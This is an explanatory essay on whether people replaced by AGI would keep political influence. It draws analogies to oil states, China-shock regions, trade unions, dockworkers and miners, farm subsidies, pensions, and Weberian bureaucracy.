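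This order of events matters because a rentier state's rulers can use oil money to avoid granting political rights. Norwegians already had those rights and could vote out any government that kept the money for itself. This pattern seems to hold more widely. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

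However, Norway's government has always needed its people's work and taxes. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians still pay high taxes on what they earn and buy. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a large oil income, but it doesn't show whether the vote alone would protect people whose work and taxes the state no longer needed.

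### The "intelligence curse"

Drago and Laine fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could put people everywhere in the position of citizens of oil states. By AGI they mean AI that could do most economically valuable work better than people. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people largely because they need or fear them, and that AI would weaken both reasons.

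Drago and Laine expect automation to begin at the bottom of large office-based firms. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off one level of employees after another, until some firms had no human managers either. Governments would collect less tax from wages and more from companies that make or use AI. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. If government revenue began to resemble that of oil states, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

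Some people reply that we will always want humans to do some work, such as teaching. Drago and Laine agree that parents may still want human teachers, but ask who would pay for the schools. Parents without wages could not, and the government would no longer profit from educating future workers.

Drago and Laine think the curse would be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil states still need some people to run their industry, offices and armies. They also have a reason to develop other businesses, because they know the oil will run out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it would keep improving. Drago and Laine also doubt that people could win lasting concessions by threatening revolt, as Omanis did, both because of the commitment problem and because AI surveillance and armed drones might prevent revolts.

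### Is AI enough like oil?

An oil field can't be moved, so whoever controls the land can keep collecting the rent. AI companies have to keep spending to stay ahead of their rivals, and competition can push down their prices. Suppose an AI system can do a day's office work at a cost of $10, and a person charges $200 for the same work. A company with no rivals could charge almost $200 and keep nearly $190. If several companies sold similar systems, the price might fall close to $10, and most of the gain would go to their customers. The government could not then fund itself by taxing a few AI companies. These companies could also move some of their business abroad.

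Drago and Laine see competition as part of the problem. A firm that keeps expensive staff may lose business to one that replaces them, and a country that taxes AI heavily to support its citizens may fall behind others. They also expect a few companies to dominate AI because it requires so much capital, and owners of land, energy and computer hardware to do well too.

The office example supports them on one point. An employer has little reason to pay a person much more than $10 for work that AI can do for $10, no matter how many companies sell AI. Competition among those companies would make many goods cheaper, but it would not restore the worker's bargaining power. It could still matter politically, because a government that taxed many businesses would depend on more people than one funded by a single company's profits.

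Another objection is that discoveries of oil and other resources have rarely undone established democracies. Britain and the United States have produced large amounts of oil without becoming autocracies. Guyana is a newer test. It began producing oil only in 2019 and is much less wealthy than Norway was. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics in the ways the theory predicts, though it is still early. Venezuela lost its democracy in this century, but a sudden discovery can't explain the collapse, because the country had depended on oil since long before that democracy began in 1958.

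Drago and Laine largely accept this point and say democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse. They want to make democratic institutions more responsive before AI weakens people's other sources of influence. They would also spread control of AI widely so that ordinary people could earn a living with it, and build defenses against AI disasters so that governments had less reason to centralize control. But they doubt that many countries could copy Norway quickly, because few have institutions as strong and freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. The research on oil gives them more reason to worry about countries that are already autocracies when AI takes over the work than about established democracies.

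## Industrial regions and trade unions

Industrial workers in the United States and Britain have already experienced a smaller version of what Drago and Laine fear. Since the mid-twentieth century, imports, machines and new fuels have replaced much of their work, but the workers have kept the vote. Many also belonged to trade unions, which could call strikes and help members use their votes.

### The China shock

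China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Many economists had expected any harm to workers in rich countries to be mild and widely shared, since a laid-off furniture worker could move to another industry or city. To test this, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 *commuting zones*, groups of counties where people both live and work.

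The researchers measured each zone's exposure from what it made before the shock. Suppose Chinese imports capture an extra 20% of the American furniture market and none of the aircraft market. A zone with a tenth of its workers in furniture has an exposure of 2 points (0.10 × 20), while a zone that only builds aircraft has an exposure of zero. Imports might also rise because American demand is growing. To separate that from changes in China, the researchers used China's sales to other rich countries to predict its sales to the United States. If Chinese furniture is also gaining market share in Germany and Japan, the cause is probably a change in China.

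Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, followed US commuting zones until 2019, nearly a decade after Chinese competition had stopped intensifying. They estimate that this competition lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the total fall. Other jobs made up for little of the loss, and 86% of it remained as a lower overall employment rate. Places with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst. Government benefits rose slightly but replaced very little of the lost income.

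The number of jobs lost nationwide is harder to estimate. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that trade with China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the decline in those years. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* gives a much larger share, 59.3%, for 2001 to 2019. A critique from the think tank AEI argues that people often misread this research, which mainly compares areas with one another and does not measure the overall effect of trade with China. The 2021 paper acknowledges this limit and accepts that the country as a whole probably gained a little from the trade. But about 6.3% of Americans lost real income even after accounting for cheaper goods, according to the Stanford summary.

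### Places recovered, but workers mostly did not

Later research followed individual workers as well as places. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of jobs in the exposed zones more than recovered after 2010, but the population grew faster, so the share of people in work stayed low. The new jobs were mostly in shops, restaurants, schools and health care, and about two-thirds of the overall growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

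Most of the people who took these jobs had not lost factory work. Many had been children when the shock began, and others were immigrants taking their first American job. Women accounted for more than three-quarters of the net growth in employment.

Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, though their pay grew more slowly than that of similar workers elsewhere. Some stopped working, and only a few moved into other industries. They also became less likely to leave the area, perhaps because they could not afford to move or did not want to leave relatives. The hand-loom weavers had also stayed in a failing trade while younger people found work elsewhere. More than half of the decline in manufacturing employment came from young people not entering the sector.

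Employment in a town can rise while the people who suffered the original loss are no better off. Politicians who look only at the number of jobs might conclude that the problem has solved itself.

### How the exposed regions voted

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied American elections from 2000 to 2016. Greater exposure to Chinese imports made voters more likely to elect a conservative Republican to Congress in counties with a white majority, and a liberal Democrat in counties where minorities were the majority. Moderate Democrats lost seats in both kinds of county. In presidential elections, exposed counties moved toward the Republicans. This shift began before Donald Trump ran for president, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence for this shift "strong though not definitive".

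In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig used a similar method to study Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for leaving was about 2 percentage points higher where exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation higher. The effect was modest, but Leave won with only 51.9% of the vote. People in exposed regions were more likely to support leaving even if they worked in services or had retired, so they seem to have reacted to what had happened to their region as well as to their own jobs.

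People can vote out of anger about an economic loss without changing its cause. Britain's departure from the European Union, for example, did not protect its factories from Chinese competition.

### Tariffs as a response

Trump's tariffs targeted the cause more directly. In 2018 and 2019 his administration raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21%, promising to bring back manufacturing jobs. China raised its own tariffs on American goods from 8% to 21.8%, and the US government paid farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost exports.

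*Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) compared zones that made protected goods with zones that did not. Through 2023, the tariffs had no clear effect on employment or earnings in the protected zones. The best estimate is that they raised the average zone's employment rate by 0.07 percentage points, which is too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. China's tariffs reduced employment at first, but that effect faded.

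Firms protected by tariffs sold more, at least for a while, but half or more of the increase came from higher prices. They also raised spending on machinery considerably more than spending on wages. The tariffs reduced foreign competition but gave firms no particular reason to meet the extra demand by hiring.

The import tariffs were more successful politically. On average, they raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 and 2024 elections. By the same estimates, without the trade war he would have lost Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024, and would have won Pennsylvania, and with it the presidency, by only about 4,000 votes.

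| | Zones with a large China shock | Zones with a small China shock |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of the trade war on employment rate | +0.08 points | +0.03 points |
| Estimated effect on Republican vote share | +1.07 points | +0.46 points |

Voters seem to have understood the tariffs' economic effects. People in protected zones were no more likely than others to say their household income had improved. In a national poll in August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them. Autor and colleagues suggest that voters were rewarding Trump for confronting China. The effect was larger in places that Chinese competition had hurt most, which fits this explanation, but the study cannot observe voters' motives directly.

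The industrial regions had gained political influence in the sense that governments changed policy to win their support. Joe Biden's administration kept most of the tariffs when it took office in 2021. But the regions' economic relevance and incomes had not recovered. If voters reward politicians for taking their side whether or not it helps them, politicians have less reason to look for policies that work.

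Tariffs rose much further after Trump returned to office in 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law he had used for many of them did not authorize tariffs, and he turned to other trade laws. American manufacturing employment fell during 2025, but no one can tell from the national total what would have happened without the new tariffs. The best regional evidence still covers only the first trade war.

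### Why money may not make up for a lost job

Governments could instead pay displaced workers. Earlier research on automation has found that welfare benefits often do little to stop them from turning to right-wing populist parties, even though those parties may not favor more generous benefits. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) suggests that benefits may fall short because a job provides purpose, company and standing as well as pay.

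Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year and has other benefits worth $8,000 to the worker, who would value the free time gained from not working at $3,000. Making up for the loss of the job would take $55,000 a year, so even replacing the full salary would leave the worker worse off. Someone who disliked the job and valued the free time more might happily accept $40,000.

Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in the summer of 2026 to see how common each attitude was, with support from Google DeepMind. Among the workers he could classify, 33% cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society, 26% about pay and benefits, 23% about company and belonging, and 17% about status. The proportions were similar for rich and poor workers.

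Jacobs then asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising to 120%. About three-quarters would leave for their full salary, and 20% would refuse even the highest offer. Among those who valued the work for its own sake, 23% would refuse, compared with 14% of those who worked mainly for pay.

These answers only partly support the idea that money cannot replace work. Most people said they would take the money. Workers who cared most about status accepted the lowest offers, although many researchers blame lost status for the populist reaction. More than half of these workers said they would look for other paid work or start a business, so they may have seen the income as a chance to move up. Jacobs also found no significant link between fear of losing one's job to AI and support for populist parties in any of the four groups.

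Quitting voluntarily also differs from being laid off along with half the town. A person who takes an offer to quit may still have colleagues to visit and a local bar that can stay open. The survey was not designed to measure these losses, and its Indian respondents were unusually urban and educated.

A simpler explanation for why compensation has failed to calm resentment is that governments have provided so little of it. No government offered the victims of the China shock anything close to their old salary for life. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found in 2011 that President George W. Bush lost fewer votes over trade-related layoffs in 2004 in places where more of the affected workers had qualified for federal training and income support. Money may therefore reduce political anger even if it does not fully make up for the loss.

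### The decline of American unions

In the mid-1950s, about a third of American employees belonged to a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) puts the share at 20.1% in 1983 and 10.0% in 2025. Only 5.9% of private-sector workers are now members, compared with 32.9% of public-sector workers. These figures may overstate unions' strength. Jacobin's *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025* (2026) notes that they do not reflect Trump's March 2025 order telling agencies to ignore the contracts and bargaining rights of nearly a million federal workers.

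One explanation for the decline is that jobs moved away from the factories, mines and railroads where unions were strong. A new workplace usually starts without a union, so membership falls unless unions keep recruiting. Imports and machines also made strikes less effective. Another explanation is that law and politics turned against unions. A 1947 act let states pass *right-to-work laws*, which stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees. Employers became more willing to fight unions, especially after President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

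Canada helps separate these explanations because its economy went through many of the same changes, but its laws are friendlier to unions. About 30% of Canadian employees still belong to unions, which suggests that American law and employers' resistance mattered a good deal. But membership in Canada's private sector has also fallen, to about 15%, so economic change was probably important too. Public-sector unions have held up better in both countries, partly because cities cannot import services such as firefighting.

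The decline affected people's incomes. Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu (2021) used old opinion polls covering about 980,000 people to trace union membership back to 1936. They found that union households consistently earned roughly 10 to 20% more than similar non-union households. When unions were at their largest, their members were less educated and less often white than other Americans, so this extra income went largely to people who would otherwise have earned little. They conclude that unions explain a significant part of the sharp fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s.

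Unions also affected how much political influence workers had through voting. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson (2018) compared neighboring counties across state borders where only one of the two states had a right-to-work law. The laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points and turnout by 2 to 3 points. Under these laws, unions had less money for campaigns and contacted fewer voters, and fewer working-class people served in legislatures.

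Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller (2021) compared votes in the House of Representatives with the opinions of richer and poorer constituents in each district. Representatives generally followed the rich more closely, but those from districts with relatively strong unions responded about equally to both groups. These districts may differ in other ways that the researchers could not fully control for. Still, the two studies together suggest that a displaced worker's vote can lose some of its influence even though the law counts it equally. Workers need someone to tell them what their representative is doing and to get them to the polls, and unions had often done both.

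### The dockworkers' bargain

Unions have sometimes traded their power for a share of the gains from new machinery. In the 1950s, gangs of dockworkers still loaded most ships by hand. On the US West Coast, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) had won rules that limited the weight of each load and set a minimum gang size. Some rules required dockworkers to unload and restack cargo that truck drivers had already stacked. The union's president, Harry Bridges, thought machines would come eventually and that members should get something in return for giving up the rules while employers still had to pay to remove them.

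In October 1960 the ILWU and the employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It let the employers change their methods and use smaller gangs in return for paying about $29 million over five and a half years. Fully registered dockworkers received a promise that they would not lose their jobs to machines, a guaranteed minimum income if work became scarce, and money to retire. A man with 25 years of service could collect $7,920 at 65, or retire early on monthly payments.

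To see why the timing mattered, suppose new methods would save employers $20 million a year and cost dockworkers $6 million in lost pay. While the union can block the change, any payment to the dockworkers between $6 million and $20 million leaves both sides better off. Once employers can make the change without the union's consent, they still save $20 million but no longer need to compensate the dockworkers.

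Trade grew so quickly in the 1960s that the income guarantee went unused. Containers then cut the need for labor much further, and after a long strike in 1971–72 the union won a new guarantee. The employers had good reason to keep their promises because the union could still close the ports that every ship had to use. This put the dockworkers in a better position than a group that gives up its only bargaining power in exchange for future payments. They remained well paid, and in 2023 the ILWU won a six-year contract that raised wages by 32%.

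The agreement did not give casual or partially registered workers the same guarantees as core members. Young people who might once have found work on the docks received nothing and had no vote on the agreement.

### The miners' defeat

British coal miners had once been at least as powerful. Their strikes in 1972 and 1974 caused severe power shortages, and during the second, Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election and lost. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government dropped a plan to close pits because it was not ready for a strike.

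The government then prepared for a strike. Power stations built up large stocks of coal and arranged to burn more oil. In March 1984 the state-owned National Coal Board announced that it would close about 20 pits, cutting some 20,000 jobs. The National Union of Mineworkers went on strike, but it did not hold a national ballot, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Spring was also a poor time to start, since demand for coal was falling. The police made more than 11,000 arrests during the dispute. Power stations kept supplying electricity through the winter, and in March 1985 the miners went back to work without an agreement.

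The country still burned a great deal of coal, so the miners' work still had value, but they could no longer cause a crisis by striking. A power station can store coal for months, whereas a shipping company cannot store the work of unloading a ship. The ILWU also stayed united along the whole coast, while the miners' union was split.

The miners also had less to bargain with in other ways. Ports were becoming more productive, so employers could pay dockworkers out of the savings, but many pits were losing money. The government was also willing to bear heavy costs to defeat the miners' union. A more flexible union leadership might have won slower closures or better support for mining towns, but probably not the dockworkers' terms.

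Miners who lost their jobs received payments, and under the 1984 terms many could get £1,000 for each year of service if they left. But each man decided on his own whether to leave, and the payments didn't bring new employers to mining areas. By the end of 1994, when the government privatized the industry, the great majority of pits had closed. The researchers Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill found that many former miners never appeared in the unemployment figures, because they had left the workforce and were living on sickness benefits.

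People in former mining areas could still vote, and both main parties later competed for their support. In 2019 the Conservatives won Bolsover, a Derbyshire mining seat that had always elected Labour. Both parties' manifestos in 2024 addressed the miners' complaints about their pension fund, from which the government had taken billions of pounds in return for guaranteeing it. That autumn, almost forty years after the strike ended, the new Labour government handed over a £1.5 billion reserve, which raised the pensions of about 112,000 former miners by nearly a third.

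## Farmers and pensioners

British miners lost most of their influence once the government could maintain the electricity supply without them. Farmers in rich countries have kept much of theirs, although they account for a tiny share of jobs and output. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. Some writers on AI hope that people replaced by machines could live as pensioners do now.

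### Fewer farmers, plenty of support

In 1850, about 64% of American workers were in agriculture (Historical Statistics of the United States). The farm share of the population fell from 39% in 1900 to 17% in 1945 and 1% by the early 2000s (Effland and Dimitri 2005, *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy*). Farms accounted for 1.2% of American jobs in 2022 (Kassel 2023, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*) and 0.8% of GDP in 2023 (USDA Economic Research Service, *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*).

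The federal government began supporting farm prices on a large scale in 1933, when about a quarter of Americans still lived on farms, and has continued ever since. Good (2026) reports in *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline* that the government is expected to pay farmers $43.6 billion directly in 2026. That equals about 30% of their forecast net income of $143.6 billion, and it excludes crop insurance payouts and government loans. The payments vary widely from year to year. After inflation, they fell from $57.7 billion in 2020 to $10.7 billion in 2024.

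Europe is similar. Around 1960, farming employed more than a fifth of workers in the six founding members of what became the European Union (EU). Today it employs about 4% of EU workers, and agriculture contributed 1.2% of the EU's GDP in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Performance of the agricultural sector* (2025). Farm policy still takes up about a third of the EU budget.

Farmers produce a small share of GDP, but people would go hungry if they all stopped work. Still, rich countries can import food, and no single farm matters much to the supply, so farmers have lost some of their economic relevance. Farm subsidies go to the people who still farm, while most of the families who left the land, including the cotton pickers of the American South, got little or nothing for leaving.

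### Why rich countries subsidize farmers

Poor countries have usually taxed their farmers, while rich ones subsidize them. Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, review this pattern using World Bank data on 82 countries between 1955 and 2010. Their main measure, the *relative rate of assistance*, compares what policy does for farmers with what it does for other producers, mainly manufacturers:

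relative rate = 100 × [(100 + A) / (100 + B) − 1]

Here A is the percentage by which government policy raises farmers' returns, and B is the same percentage for the other producers. If tariffs raise farm prices by 20% and factory prices by 50%, the relative rate is −20%. Farmers have a tariff, but policy as a whole still favors industry.

| Relative rate of assistance to farmers (%) | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
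|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −13 | 42 | 126 | 180 | 148 |
| Taiwan | −4 | 3 | 20 | 47 | 63 |
| China | no data | no data | −54 | −17 | 2 |
| India | −51 | −41 | −11 | −13 | 0 |

South Korea and Taiwan went from taxing farmers to subsidizing them as they industrialized. The tendency of rich countries to subsidize farmers and poor ones to tax them therefore doesn't only reflect lasting differences between regions such as Europe and Africa. Income per person and how well a country's farms compete abroad account for 59% of the worldwide variation in farm taxes and subsidies, but much less of the variation among rich countries.

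One explanation is that subsidies cost everyone else less as the number of farmers falls. If half of all households farm, giving each of them $10,000 costs each non-farming household $10,000. If one household in fifty farms, it costs the others about $204 each. Food prices also matter less to people as they get richer. In a poor country, workers spend much of their pay on food, so employers also oppose high food prices, which would force them to raise wages. American households spend about 13% of their budgets on food, and only part of that reaches farmers.

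Another explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that small groups organize more easily than large ones. A farmer benefits from a subsidy whether or not he helped to lobby for it, so he is tempted to leave the work to others. Members of a small group can pressure anyone who does this, but a large group has to offer something that only members can get, such as cheap insurance. Olson's argument fits farmers less well than people often suppose because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, even rich countries have many farmers, and their interests conflict. In the late nineteenth century, many European livestock farmers opposed the tariffs that grain growers wanted. Farmers today get help from food processors and other large companies that lobby for some of the same policies.

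Decline may even make lobbying more worthwhile. When a growing industry wins a subsidy, new firms enter and compete away the gains. Few newcomers enter a shrinking industry, so the people already in it can keep more of what they win.

Farmers also tend to have electoral influence out of proportion to their numbers. Each American state has two senators regardless of population, and where legislators represent single districts, rural seats can decide who governs. When European countries gave the vote to small farmers and tenants in the early twentieth century, farm protection increased. But votes can't be the whole explanation, because Communist governments also increased support for farmers without competitive elections. The Soviet Union taxed farmers heavily under Stalin and subsidized them under Brezhnev, when the country was richer.

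Support can also fall. In the EU the relative rate dropped from an average of 77% in the 1980s to 11% in 2005–10, although this measure leaves out payments that don't depend on what a farmer produces, and the EU was moving toward such payments. Anderson and colleagues think this shift helped to reduce support because it moved the cost from food prices, where few people noticed it, to the EU budget, where taxpayers could see it. Economic importance did not protect farmers' subsidies in Australia and New Zealand, which removed nearly all their support even though farming matters far more to their exports than to those of most rich countries.

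### Tractors in the street

In early 2024 farmers across Europe blocked highways and city centers with tractors to protest fuel costs, cheap imports and environmental rules. A few thousand people with tractors can stop traffic in a capital, and the police can't easily drag the vehicles away. Within weeks the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, withdrew a plan to halve the use of pesticides. It later dropped a rule that made many farmers set aside 4% of their arable land to qualify for subsidies. Germany slowed its plan to end a subsidy for farm diesel, and a new government restored the subsidy in full from 2026.

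The tractor protests only partly explain the EU's concessions to farmers. The European Parliament had already voted down the pesticide plan in November 2023, before the largest protests, and populist parties were courting rural voters ahead of the European elections in June 2024. Still, the EU retreated quickly on set-aside land, reversing a policy that was already in force.

A trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur was a harder test, because other industries wanted it. Farmers feared competition from South American beef and poultry, and thousands protested in Brussels in December 2025. They won a delay and a Commission offer to make about €45 billion available to farmers earlier in the next long-term budget, but they could not stop EU leaders from signing in January 2026. The Commission's original proposal for that budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034, had reserved about €300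 billion for farmers, compared with €387 billion for farm policy in the current one.

A US law of July 2025 increased farm support by roughly $66 billion over ten years and cut food aid for poor households by about $187 billion. Some 42 million people were receiving food aid, and the country has fewer than 2 million farms. In December 2025 the government announced another $12 billion for farmers, many of whom had lost sales to China in the trade war. These decisions fit the theory that a small, organized group can do better than a large, scattered one. They also fit the simpler explanation that most farmers vote Republican and Republicans were in power.

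### How a pension created a voting bloc

In the early twentieth century, old people were among the poorest and least politically powerful Americans, according to Harvard Magazine's account of research by the political scientist Andrea Campbell. Men usually worked as long as they could and then relied on family or charity. Congress created Social Security, the federal pension program, in 1935 and later made it much more generous. Campbell argues that the program turned older people into a political force. It gave them enough money and free time to take part in politics, and a benefit to defend. It also gave politicians and lobby groups a reason to treat them as a bloc.

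Older Americans have also become healthier and better educated, which could explain part of the change. Richer people are usually more active in politics. But *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002) found that older people on low and middle incomes, who depend most on Social Security, were more likely than wealthy ones to vote, give money or write to their representatives over the program. This is the best evidence for Campbell's argument, because better health and schooling would not produce that pattern.

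A benefit doesn't always create support for the politicians who provide it. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* studied Old Age Assistance, a program for the elderly poor that also began in 1935. In Republican-leaning counties, the program brought more elderly Republicans to the polls, which lost President Franklin Roosevelt votes.

About 75% of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with about 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Politicians have noticed that older people vote more. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan's administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired early, and the Senate condemned the idea by 96 votes to 0. Two years later, with the program about to run out of money, Congress raised the normal retirement age from 65 to 67, but the full increase applied only to people born in 1960 or later, who were then 23 or younger. People who had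 already retired kept their benefits, though Congress delayed an inflation increase by six months and introduced a tax on the benefits of those with higher incomes.

### Britain's triple lock

Since 2011 British governments have had a policy of raising the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth, and 2.5%. This *triple lock* makes pensions rise faster than both prices and earnings when the economy is unstable. Suppose prices rise by 10% and earnings by 5% in one year, and prices rise by 2% and earnings by 7% in the next. Over the two years, prices and earnings each go up by about 12%, but the pension goes up by almost 18%.

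Britain's official budget forecaster estimated in 2025 that the policy would cost £15.5 billion a year by 2029–30, about three times the original expectation. The government suspended the earnings part for one year, in 2022, because the end of pandemic furloughs had distorted the wage figures. Otherwise the lock has stayed in place through several changes of prime minister and long restraint in other public spending, and both main parties promised to keep it at the 2024 election.

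That year the new Labour government tried to make a smaller saving by taking the winter fuel payment, worth £200 or £300 a year to a household, away from about 10 million pensioners. After bad local election results in May 2025, it restored the payment to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, about three-quarters of the total.

### Greece cuts its pensions

Greek pensioners could vote too, and there were a lot of them. In 2010 the Greek government could no longer borrow on the markets, so it turned to other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund, which demanded spending cuts in return for loans. Over the next few years Greece cut pensions repeatedly and abolished the extra payments that most pensioners had received at Christmas, at Easter and in the summer. Some of the larger pensions fell by more than a third.

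Greek pensioners used almost every means they had to fight pension cuts, including marches and lawsuits. In June 2015 the country's highest administrative court ruled that some of the cuts made in 2012 were unconstitutional. Voters had elected a party that promised to end the cuts, and in July 61% rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. About a week later the government accepted a new loan with similar terms because it needed the lenders' money more urgently than its voters' approval. More pension cuts followed.

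Greece kept paying pensions, and many families lived on a grandparent's pension when younger members lost their jobs. The case suggests that a vote protects people less when the money comes from someone who doesn't answer to the voters.

### Could everyone live like a retiree?

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest case that people could live well without jobs. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have a stake in the answer. They accept that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to survive, but argue that people would still receive investment income, rent and government benefits, as retirees do today, and that these would grow with the economy. Rich countries spent less than 10% of GDP on social programs in the early twentieth century and now spend between 15 and 35%. Barnett and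 colleagues expect this trend to continue, since societies have tended to support the people for whom work is hardest and least useful. They also take the growth in spending as a sign that the rich have limited political power, because the rich would otherwise have stopped it.

Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. AI systems would take the migrants' place. They calculate that if GDP and tax revenue grew tenfold, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

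Paying $150,000 a year to some 270 million adults would take about $40 trillion annually. Federal revenue could roughly cover that if it grew tenfold, to a little over $50 trillion. But more than four-fifths of today's revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If wages collapsed, revenue would grow with GDP only if Congress taxed profits and property far more heavily than it does now. Whether it would do so depends on how much influence people without jobs still had.

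People replaced by AI would start with more voting power than pensioners have. Retirees are a minority who need other voters to accept the cost of their pensions, whereas people without work would be nearly the whole electorate. But the Greek case shows that voting power may not be enough. If most of a government's revenue came from a few AI companies that could move abroad or withhold their services, it might have to put their demands ahead of what voters wanted.

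Pensioners can also say that they earned their benefits. This claim helps them politically but gives them less legal protection than many people think. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no contractual right to Social Security, so Congress can change the benefits. People born after full automation would lack even the moral claim, because they would never have worked. They could still receive public support, as New Zealand bases its state pension on age and years of residence, regardless of work history.

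Younger people are willing to pay for pensions because most have parents and most expect to grow old, so a cut threatens their own future as well. AI systems would have neither reason to care. The people who owned or controlled them might care, but they could support their own relatives without supporting everyone else's.

The comparison is weakest where it assumes that the state needs human workers. Most public pensions pay today's retirees out of today's wages, and workers accept this because they expect the same treatment later. A government that broke its promise to the old would lose the trust of the people whose taxes and labor keep it running. If machines did that work, the government would have much less to lose by breaking the promise. Qatar's rulers support citizens whose work they hardly need, but they have reason to fear those citizens' anger, and a government with automated police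 might not.

Private property would support some people even if the state did not. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that owning capital would become more valuable, because money could buy machines' labor for work that once required hiring people. That would help retirees with large portfolios but hurt anyone who starts with nothing. Defenders of the comparison add that owners of all kinds have reason to respect each other's property, since a rule that let one group take another's could later be used against the group that took it. But societies have often protected property for some people while denying it to others. American law barred enslaved people from owning anything, and English law gave a married woman's belongings to her husband.

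A government could also force owners out without confiscating their property. If it taxed land according to its most profitable use, someone living in an apartment that could hold several hundred servers might owe more than they could pay. Older homeowners have faced a milder version of this when house prices rose faster than their incomes. In California, they helped pass a 1978 ballot measure that capped property taxes and is still in force.

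## Officials and experts in place of nobles, lay people and legislatures

Farmers and pensioners have kept their benefits largely because politicians fear them. Other groups have kept the legal right to make certain decisions even after other people began making them. French nobles were still lords of their villages in 1789, but royal officials supervised how the villages were run. The US Constitution still guarantees trial by jury, but juries now decide very few cases.

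### Officials and amateurs

For centuries, *notables*, people of local standing who governed part-time and often without pay, ran much of Europe's administration. In *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), Max Weber, a German sociologist who died in 1920, compared their replacement by trained officials to the replacement of handwork by machines. Officials work full-time, keep files, follow rules and obey superiors, so they are faster and more consistent than notables. Even unpaid notables could cost the public money through delays and mistakes. Weber thought England was slow to replace its notables because they did the job unusually well. His account complements Allen's theory that governments stopped needing aristocrats once they could supervise salaried staff.

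The same expertise makes officials hard to overrule. Ministers, parliaments and kings are amateurs by comparison, and officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees against serfdom, but his officials ignored them. Weber argued that an absolute monarch is in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because he hears about the government only from the people who run it, while a constitutional monarch can also learn from public criticism.

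Weber thought officials had power over their masters mainly because they knew more. Being indispensable was not enough, since slave economies could not run without slaves either. A ruler can replace an individual official with someone who wants promotion, and an invading army can keep a whole administration working by changing the people at the top.

American states provided a rough test of this in the 1990s, when many adopted term limits for legislators. The limits removed experienced legislators without changing legislatures' legal powers. John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found that governors and agencies had more influence over legislation where the limits applied. The survey relied on legislators' own impressions, but the result is what Weber would have predicted.

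### Leaders and members

The sociologist Robert Michels, in *Oligarchy* (1970), a reprint of extracts from his 1911 book on political parties, argued that officials and experts also take over inside organizations meant to give ordinary people power. Early English unions often chose delegates by lot or by rotation. In Italy, a farm workers' representative could not negotiate with employers until every member had signed an authorization. As the work became more complicated, unions and socialist parties needed people who understood law, budgets and parliamentary procedure. They paid these people to do the work full-time, and members had to rely on summary reports.

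Leaders then became hard to dismiss because only they had the experience that came from holding the job. They could also threaten to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy's parliament gave up their seats after a disagreement with party members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. Michels summed up his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He accepted that education and a habit of criticism could weaken the tendency but did not expect them to end it.

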